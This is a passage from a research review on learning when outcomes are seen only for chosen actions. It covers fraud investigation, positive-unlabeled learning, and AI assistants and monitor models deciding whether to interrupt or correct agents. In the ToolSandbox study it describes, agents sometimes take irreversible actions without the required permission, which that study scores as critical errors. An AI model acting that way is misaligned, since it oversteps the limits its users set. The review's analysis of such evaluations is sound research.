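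The other result is that learning is consistent, meaning that the estimates converge on the truth, if an unlimited series of the chosen investigations would contain enough information to determine the weights. This condition is close to a definition, and an insurer can't use it to work out which strategies qualify. Revelas and colleagues conjecture a practical test, roughly that the investigated claims must keep varying in every feature, but they have not proved it.

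In their simulations, each claim has two features between 0 and 1, and both true weights are 1. The insurer starts out believing that the weights are 2 and 1, and always investigates the claim it considers most likely to be false, which is always one with both features at 1. The risk of such a claim depends only on the sum of the weights. After many investigations, the insurer knows that the sum is 2. But weights of 1.5 and 0.5 fit the results just as well as 1 and 1, and the starting belief pulls the estimates toward 1.5 and 0.5. More investigations of the same kind of claim can't correct the estimates.

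The proposed remedy is to investigate claims at random, with probabilities proportional to their predicted chance of fraud. In the same simulation, with 1,000 investigations in each of 50 runs, the estimates settled around the true weights, but Revelas and colleagues did not prove that this always happens. They compared the method with *Thompson sampling*, which draws a plausible fraud rate for each group of claims and investigates the group with the highest draw. Thompson sampling estimated low fraud rates poorly because it seldom investigated groups where fraud seemed rare. But the comparison favored the new method because its model had the same mathematical form as the simulated fraud.

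Payment companies get more information than insurers, because cardholders report many of the frauds that get through. But they don't learn whether the payments they block were fraudulent, so Stripe randomly let through some payments it would otherwise have blocked.

### Learning from positive and unlabeled data

An analyst may have only a list of confirmed frauds and a much longer list of everything else. *Positive and unlabeled learning* treats the cases on the second list as unknown instead of negative. *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) gives the example of medical records, which list the diseases a patient has but usually not the ones they don't have. A record with no diabetes diagnosis may still belong to someone with diabetes, since many people with the disease are undiagnosed.

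Most methods assume that the confirmed cases are "selected completely at random", which means that every true positive has the same chance c of receiving a label. Then, for a case with features x,

P(labeled | x) = c × P(positive | x).

*Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024) points out that a model that treats unlabeled cases as negative estimates the probability that a case is labeled, when the analyst wants the probability that it is positive. If c, the chance that a positive case is labeled, is 0.25, firms with a 40% and a 20% chance of fraud will appear to have chances of 10% and 5%.

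Under this assumption, counting silence as innocence leaves the order of the firms correct, so a tax office that can inspect 50 firms will choose the same 50 from either set of numbers. But it makes any fixed cutoff too strict. An office that inspects every firm above a 15% risk would inspect neither of these two, when it should inspect both. Dividing each estimate by c corrects the error.

An analyst cannot determine c from the data alone. A recorded fraud rate of 5% could come from a true rate of 5% with every fraud detected, or a true rate of 20% with a quarter detected. The analyst can estimate c from a group in which nearly everyone is guilty. If 60% of the most suspicious firms have a confirmed violation, and the analyst is sure that at least 90% of them have actually committed one, c must be between 60% and 67%.

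*Tax Fraud Detection via Bayesian Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Bourazas, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) applied this approach to 550 Greek energy firms that the tax authority had prioritized for inspection. Inspectors had confirmed violations at 37. The rest had either passed an inspection or not had one, and the data did not show which. Using the firms' reports and their links to one another, the model estimated that about five more firms were in violation, with an 80% interval from zero to eight.

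Inspectors had already revisited two of the model's six highest-ranked unconfirmed firms for other reasons, and both were in violation. This is encouraging for the ranking, although two firms are a small test. The authority chose the other four for inspection. The estimate of five hidden cases is much less certain. In simulations with 15 hidden cases, the method found about seven on average, and about four and a half when the least suspicious cases were the most likely to stay hidden.

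That second situation is common. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, note that labeled cases are often the easiest to find or the most obvious. If the chance of a label rises steadily with the true risk, the ranking stays correct, although dividing by a single c no longer gives the right probabilities. But the ranking can be wrong when people check a risky group less. Suppose 20% of one group are positive and 10% of those positives get a label. In another group, 5% are positive and 60% of those get a label. The recorded rates are 2% and 3%, so the safer group looks riskier.

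### When silence is good evidence

Silence is informative if a miss would probably have caused a complaint. Suppose 10% of a system's decisions to hold back are mistakes, and only people affected by a mistake complain. The chance that a silent case is a mistake is then

0.1 × (1 − c) / [0.1 × (1 − c) + 0.9],

where c is now the chance that a mistake leads to a complaint.

| Chance of a complaint after a mistake | Chance that a silent case is a mistake |
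|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 5% | 9.5% |

Silence is strong evidence that a decision was right if a wrong one would draw a complaint 95% of the time, but it gives the operator almost no evidence if that chance is only 5%.

Early silence may only mean that the complaint has not arrived. If a decision has a 10% chance of being a mistake, and 90% of affected people eventually complain but only 30% do so in the first week, a week of silence lowers that chance to 7%. Silence after all the complaints would have arrived lowers it to about 1%. A card company that labels last week's undisputed payments as legitimate will mislabel many frauds that cardholders have yet to dispute.

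How hard it is to complain also matters, partly because it differs between people. Bekker and Davis observe that whether a sick person sees a doctor depends on how severe their symptoms are and on their social and economic position. If one group finds it harder to complain, a system that learns from complaints will more often count its mistakes about that group as successes. Some people can't complain at all because they don't know that anything went wrong. A man with an undetected tumor has no reason to object to his normal test result, and a refused borrower can't show that they would have repaid the loan.

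An operator can estimate c, the share of mistakes that lead to complaints, by checking a random sample of the cases in which the system held back. Suppose checks on 500 cases find 20 mistakes, 4 of which had already led to complaints. The estimate of c is then 20%, which implies about five mistakes for every complaint. Because the sample contains only 20 mistakes, c could be anywhere from about 6% to 44%, and the multiplier anywhere from about 2 to 17. The operator also has to repeat the check whenever complaining becomes easier or harder, because a new complaint button, for example, could double the number of reported mistakes even if the system's error rate stayed the same.

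## AI assistants and agents that must decide whether to intervene

A coding assistant that spots a likely bug can interrupt the programmer with a suggestion or stay silent. Its developers can record whether the programmer accepts the suggestion only if the assistant interrupts. The data for predicting acceptance therefore come only from cases where it interrupted, just as the data for predicting repayment come only from loans that were made.

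When a coding assistant stays silent, its developers can see whether the programmer fixes the bug alone, which they can't see if it interrupts. They need to learn how people do both with help and without it. A lender needs to learn only how loans turn out, because it already knows that refusing one earns nothing.

The same choice arises when one AI system monitors another. The monitor can correct an agent during a task or leave it alone, and only the result of the option it chooses is recorded. But if the agent works in a simulated environment, an engineer can copy both, then run one copy with the correction and one without.

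### When is an interruption worth its cost?

Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, derive a rule for speaking from the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let a be the chance that the user would accept an offer of help, and n the chance that the user needs help. An unwanted interruption costs F, and a missed chance to give wanted help costs M. The expected costs are

speaking: (1 − a) × F

staying silent: a × n × M.

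Speaking is the cheaper choice when

a ≥ F/(F + n × M).

Suppose missing an opportunity to help is twice as bad as an unwanted interruption. If the user has a 90% chance of needing help, the assistant should speak when the chance that the user will accept it is at least 36%. If the chance of need is only 10%, the cutoff rises to 83%. PRISM first makes a quick estimate of the chance of acceptance, and runs a slower reasoning step only if that estimate is within 10 percentage points of the cutoff.

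The formula treats need and acceptance as independent, but people are more likely to accept help they need. Suppose half of users need help, and 90% of them would accept it, as would 10% of the rest. Half of all users would then accept help, so the formula puts the chance that a user both needs help and would accept it at 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. The true chance is 0.5 × 0.9, or 45%, so an assistant that followed the formula would stay silent too often.

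Fu and colleagues tested PRISM on ProactiveBench, which contains 233 test cases from coding, writing and daily life. Three language models voted on whether help was wanted. PRISM offered help in 98.9% of the cases where it was wanted, and 22.9% of its interruptions were unwanted. The share of unwanted interruptions was 27.6% for DeepSeek-R1, the larger model that supplied PRISM's training examples, and 51.9% for GPT-4o, a 2024 model.

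These results provide little evidence of how well PRISM judges when to stay silent. The published rates match 178 wanted interruptions, 53 unwanted ones, two missed chances and no correct silences. PRISM therefore seems to have spoken in 231 of the 233 cases, and to have been wrong both times it stayed silent. Ratings by human experts match 227 interruptions in 229 cases. The improvement over DeepSeek-R1 probably came from better suggestions, not from better judgment about when to stay silent. It is also unclear which rule the tests used, because the cutoff in an appendix rises with need, while the one derived above falls.

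### Would the user have managed alone?

A high chance of acceptance does not mean that help makes much difference. The figures below are invented.

| | Typing slip | Obscure bug |
|---|---|---|
| Would accept a suggestion | 80% | 40% |
| Fixed within an hour, with a suggestion | 97% | 50% |
| Fixed within an hour, left alone | 95% | 15% |
| Gain from the suggestion | 2 points | 35 points |

An assistant that speaks whenever the chance of acceptance is above 50% would point out the slip, which nearly everyone fixes anyway, and stay silent about the bug. Fu and colleagues found a related problem when they set n to 1 in every case, so that only the chance of acceptance mattered. Unwanted interruptions rose to 62.5%. They attribute the rise to users accepting help that is useful but badly timed.

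PRISM's separate estimate of need is meant to prevent this. However, its labels come from language models that read a description of the moment, and nobody observed what the user did without help. The models agreed with a panel of seven volunteers in 89% of cases, which shows that they judge need much as people do, but the volunteers did not know what would have happened without help either.

Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Service Agents*, a survey of assistants that act without a request, define the value of intervening as a difference:

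value of the best available intervention − value of silence.

Part of the value of staying silent is that the assistant can still speak later. Suppose a programmer has a 40% chance of being stuck. Interrupting has a value of 10 if the programmer is stuck and −4 otherwise. Speaking now is worth 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 4 = 1.6, which is better than never speaking. But if waiting five minutes would show whether the programmer is stuck, and help would still be worth 8 by then, waiting and speaking only if needed is worth 0.4 × 8 = 3.2. The assistant should wait, even though interrupting now would do some good on average.

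Little research measures this difference. Of 13 benchmarks and studies that Tang and colleagues compare, only three tested one policy or condition against another. Two of those used simulated users, and the third observed 12 people for about an hour each. None followed individuals over the long term. Tang and colleagues also warn that a system rewarded for acceptance will favor moments when people readily say yes, and may overlook other people who would benefit more. They recommend micro-randomized trials, like those of HeartSteps, that record the propensity for each decision.

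In *ProACT*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a test with 1,622 moments when an assistant should speak in a group discussion and 1,622 when it should not. Silence counts as correct if the group is already making progress or sorting out its own misunderstanding. Most of the cases come from real meetings and software discussions that took place without the assistant, so the later messages could show how each group managed alone, but not whether an interruption would have helped.

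### How coding tools score showing nothing

Some coding tools learn directly from which suggestions programmers accept and reject. An early approach filtered out suggestions that seemed unlikely to succeed. According to Cursor, which makes a code editor, Parth Thakkar found in 2022 that the rival tool GitHub Copilot calculated a score from 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the programmer had accepted the previous suggestion. If the score was below 15%, Copilot showed nothing. Cursor guesses that the score predicted whether the programmer would accept the suggestion.

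Cursor wanted the suggestion model itself to learn when to stay silent. ZenML, in a summary of Cursor's method, gives a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. The expected reward for a suggestion is

0.75 × a − 0.25 × (1 − a) = a − 0.25,

so the model should show it when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. This is the PRISM rule with need fixed at 1 and a missed chance three times as costly as an unwanted interruption.

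Giving silence a reward of zero is right only if the other rewards measure how much better or worse the outcome is than it would have been under silence. But in this version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75 whether it saves one keystroke or an hour. The reward that Cursor actually used also depends on the suggestion's size, but the programmer may have been able to type even a long suggestion quickly.

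Plushcap, another summary, reports that the new model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. For example, if programmers used to accept 300 of every 1,000 suggestions, they would now accept about 303 of 790. Rejections would fall from 700 to 487, so programmers would be interrupted clearly less often. These figures don't show whether programmers finished their work faster, or whether they would have welcomed some of the suggestions the new model no longer made.

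Even the recorded rejections can be unreliable. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source version of this kind of training that records a rejection if the programmer makes other edits or does not press Tab within 10 seconds. It may therefore record a rejection when a programmer spends 11 seconds reading a long suggestion and then accepts it, or reads the suggestion and types the same fix by hand.

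GitHub has also used reinforcement learning to train a Copilot model that suggests a programmer's next edit. According to Enggist, which reposted GitHub's account, the rewards came from an automated grader that scored each edit's quality. A grader can score suggestions that no programmer saw, so it avoids the problem of selective labels. But its score is only a prediction of quality, and a good edit can still be shown at a bad time.

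### Recording what the assistant withheld

The people who build an assistant can't study its decisions to stay silent without a record of what it might have said. In *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy*, Bui and Evangelopoulos (2026) propose that coding agents log the messages they considered but withheld, as well as those they showed. Their framework treats staying silent as a decision, just like notifying the developer, asking a question or drafting some work. They found no deployed coding agent whose public documentation described a meaningful calculation of how disruptive an interruption would be or an explicit choice to stay silent.

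In one of their examples, a payment provider announces that it will retire an old version of its software in two weeks. At first the agent should say nothing, because no test is failing and the developer is dealing with an unrelated incident. It should speak later, once the developer has started changing the checkout code, automated tests have produced warnings, and colleagues have agreed to switch versions that week. A log of shown messages would contain only the second decision, so nobody could tell whether the agent had chosen to wait or had failed to notice the announcement.

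To evaluate such decisions, Bui and Evangelopoulos suggest running an agent in shadow mode, similar to a hospital's silent trial. Reviewers would then label a sample of moments, including quiet periods, using only the information available at the time. Without the quiet periods, the agent would get no credit for leaving people alone. They warn against treating every completed task as a missed chance to help, or every dismissed alert as a mistake.

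A log of withheld messages shows what happened when an assistant stayed silent, but not what would have happened if it had spoken. Suppose an assistant finds 1,000 bugs that it would normally not mention. If it withholds all 1,000 warnings and 850 of the programmers fix the bug within a day, the assistant's developers learn only that 85% fix it without a warning. If it instead shows a random 200 of the warnings, the developers can use the log to find the 800 silent cases and compare the two groups. If 188 of the 200 warned programmers fix the bug within a day, compared with 680 of the other 800, the warnings raise the rate from 85% to 94%.

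### Copying the agent and trying every action

A simulation can show what happens after each choice at the same moment. Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Doubt*, did this in ToolSandbox, a simulated environment where language-model agents use software tools to complete tasks. They collected their data as follows:

1. They saved the state of the environment at a point where the agent had to choose its next action.
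2. They made a copy for each kind of action available: asking the user, looking something up, making a reversible change or making an irreversible one.
3. In each copy, they forced the agent to take that kind of action for one turn, then let it finish the task in its own way.
4. They scored each copy as success minus interaction cost, minus 1 for a critical error, meaning an irreversible action without the required permission.

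A branch that succeeds at a cost of 0.3 scores 0.7, while one that fails at a cost of 0.2 and makes a critical error scores −1.2. The researchers scored 3,115 branches from 1,036 decision points, then trained a small model, the controller, to predict the scores and choose the best kind of action.

Training the controller to rank the branches from each decision point, as well as predict their outcomes, raised the average score of its choices by 0.031. Its choices still scored only 0.009 higher than always taking the single best kind of action, while perfect choices would have scored 0.111 higher. On 89 unfamiliar families of tasks, the controller had no advantage.

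When the controller could intervene throughout a task, it overrode the agent at 93% of decision points and lowered the benchmark score by 0.071 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each branch in the training data covered only one forced turn followed by the agent's own choices, so the data could not show the effects of repeated intervention.

Liu and colleagues added a rule that hands control back to the agent once the controller proposes the same kind of action three times in a row. For example, if the controller proposes asking a question and then proposes three lookups, it skips the third lookup and the agent finishes the task alone. With this rule, the controller intervened at 23% of decision points, and the agent scored 0.034 higher than it did unaided. In a separate comparison, handing back control later, after five repeats, cut the gain from 0.036 to 0.012, and on unfamiliar tasks it turned a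 gain of 0.023 into a loss of 0.007.

The evidence for the improvement is weak. Intervals that allow for differences between task families include zero, and critical errors became slightly more common. A simple schedule that intervened about as often as the controller, always with the same kind of action, gained 0.008. The difference between the two gains was too uncertain to show that the controller's choices mattered.

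The branches also omit the option most relevant to intervention, leaving the agent alone. Each branch forces an action, so the data can help a controller choose between corrections but do not directly measure whether making a correction is better than making none. A branch with no forced action would have supplied that comparison.

### What the copies can't show

A single run of a branch is an unreliable measure of its value. When Liu and colleagues repeated their labeling, the action labeled best changed at 345 of 725 decision points, even though they had set the agent's output to be as predictable as possible. Averaging several runs of each branch would reduce this error but would take more computation.

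Scoring can reintroduce the missing-outcome problem even when every branch runs. In another test environment, Liu and colleagues stopped most branches after a fixed number of turns. The environment gave zero to any task that had not ended naturally, so nearly every branch scored zero. Handing the task to a human ended it at once, so it was the only action that could score more. Two controllers trained on the resulting labels chose to hand off in all 6,771 test decisions. The researchers recognized that the scoring had caused this and drew no conclusion about the controllers' ability.

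Engineers can copy a code repository to test whether a suggested fix works, but they can't copy a real user. A simulated user may not lose concentration as a person would. According to research cited by Bui and Evangelopoulos, programmers need 10 to 15 minutes to recover from an interruption while fixing a bug, and 30 to 60 minutes during work on architecture or security. To measure such effects in real users, engineers still have to compare groups of people.

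### An accurate warning can still do harm

Predicting an agent's failure is a different task from preventing it. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) study a critic, a small language model that watches an agent and intervenes when it predicts that the agent will fail. The critic either undoes the agent's last action and lets it try again, or adds a warning to the agent's instructions.

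An intervention can rescue a task that would have failed or spoil one that would have succeeded. If p is the failure rate without the critic, r the share of failures it rescues and d the share of successes it disrupts, then

change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d.

If an agent succeeds at 80 of 100 tasks, a critic with a recovery rate of 30% and a disruption rate of 10% rescues 6 of the 20 failures but spoils 8 of the 80 successes. The success rate falls by 2 percentage points, even though the critic is three times as likely to rescue a failing task as to spoil a successful one, because there are four times as many successes as failures.

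The critic helps only if p is above d/(r + d), which is 25% in this example. An engineer could also make the critic worthwhile by raising the recovery rate r above 40% or lowering the disruption rate d below 7.5%.

The critic in the study had an AUC of 0.94 on tasks it had not seen in training. On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, its effect depended heavily on the agent. MiniMax-M2.1's success rate fell from 64% to 38% when the critic could undo the agent's actions. GLM-4.7 stayed at 70.3%, and Qwen-3-8B fell from 57% to 54.7% in the best version.

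In one run of 100 questions, the critic's interventions corrected 7 of Qwen-3-8B's 42 failures but turned 11 of its 58 successes into failures, for a net loss of 4 correct answers. The critic intervened at least three times on 78 questions. Because the agent failed only 42 when left alone, at least 36 of those 78 were questions it had answered correctly. A critic with a high AUC can still raise many false alarms at a particular cutoff.

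The disruptions on HotPotQA came from interventions in the agent's first steps, when it often already had the right answer. For example, the agent immediately identified which star of the TV series *Roseanne* appears in the film *Scream 2*. After the critic intervened, the agent began searching, and the critic kept intervening until the agent ran out of steps without giving an answer. For MiniMax-M2.1, the share of questions that ended with no answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

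Interventions did better where the agent usually failed. On ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks, warnings from the critic raised Qwen-3-8B's success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%. Vasudev and colleagues had used a 50-task pilot to predict a gain. Intervening rescued 12% of the runs that would have failed and disrupted 56% of those that would have succeeded, so it would help only if the agent's failure rate without it was above about 82%. The agent's failure rate in the pilot was 89%.

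The paper recommends running a pilot like this before turning on a critic, which is sensible, but the estimates can be rough. The pilot's figures are consistent with three runs of the 50 tasks with only 16 successes, 9 of which the critic spoiled, so the 56% disruption rate rests on very few cases. The pooled counts for MiniMax-M2.1 are also puzzling, because 61 recoveries and 62 disruptions don't fit a loss of 26 points.

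Chance also affects the recovery and disruption rates, because an agent can succeed in one attempt and fail in the next without any intervention. Taking the better of two attempts would raise Qwen-3-8B's success rate on HotPotQA from 57% to 68%. If both attempts were made without the critic, about 11 questions in 100 would therefore look like recoveries and another 11 like disruptions. The net change is still correct on average, but the separate rates partly measure the agent's inconsistency, so they aren't reliable for tasks with a different failure rate.

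Vasudev and colleagues estimate that even a critic that intervened only on attempts that were going to fail would raise success on HotPotQA by only 4 to 8 points. Letting the agent finish two attempts and always choosing the better one would add 7 to 11 points, since nothing interrupts either attempt, but this requires a reliable way to tell which is better. When they used the critic to choose between a successful attempt and a failed one, it chose correctly in 7 of 11 cases for GLM-4.7 and 2 of 8 for Qwen-3-8B.
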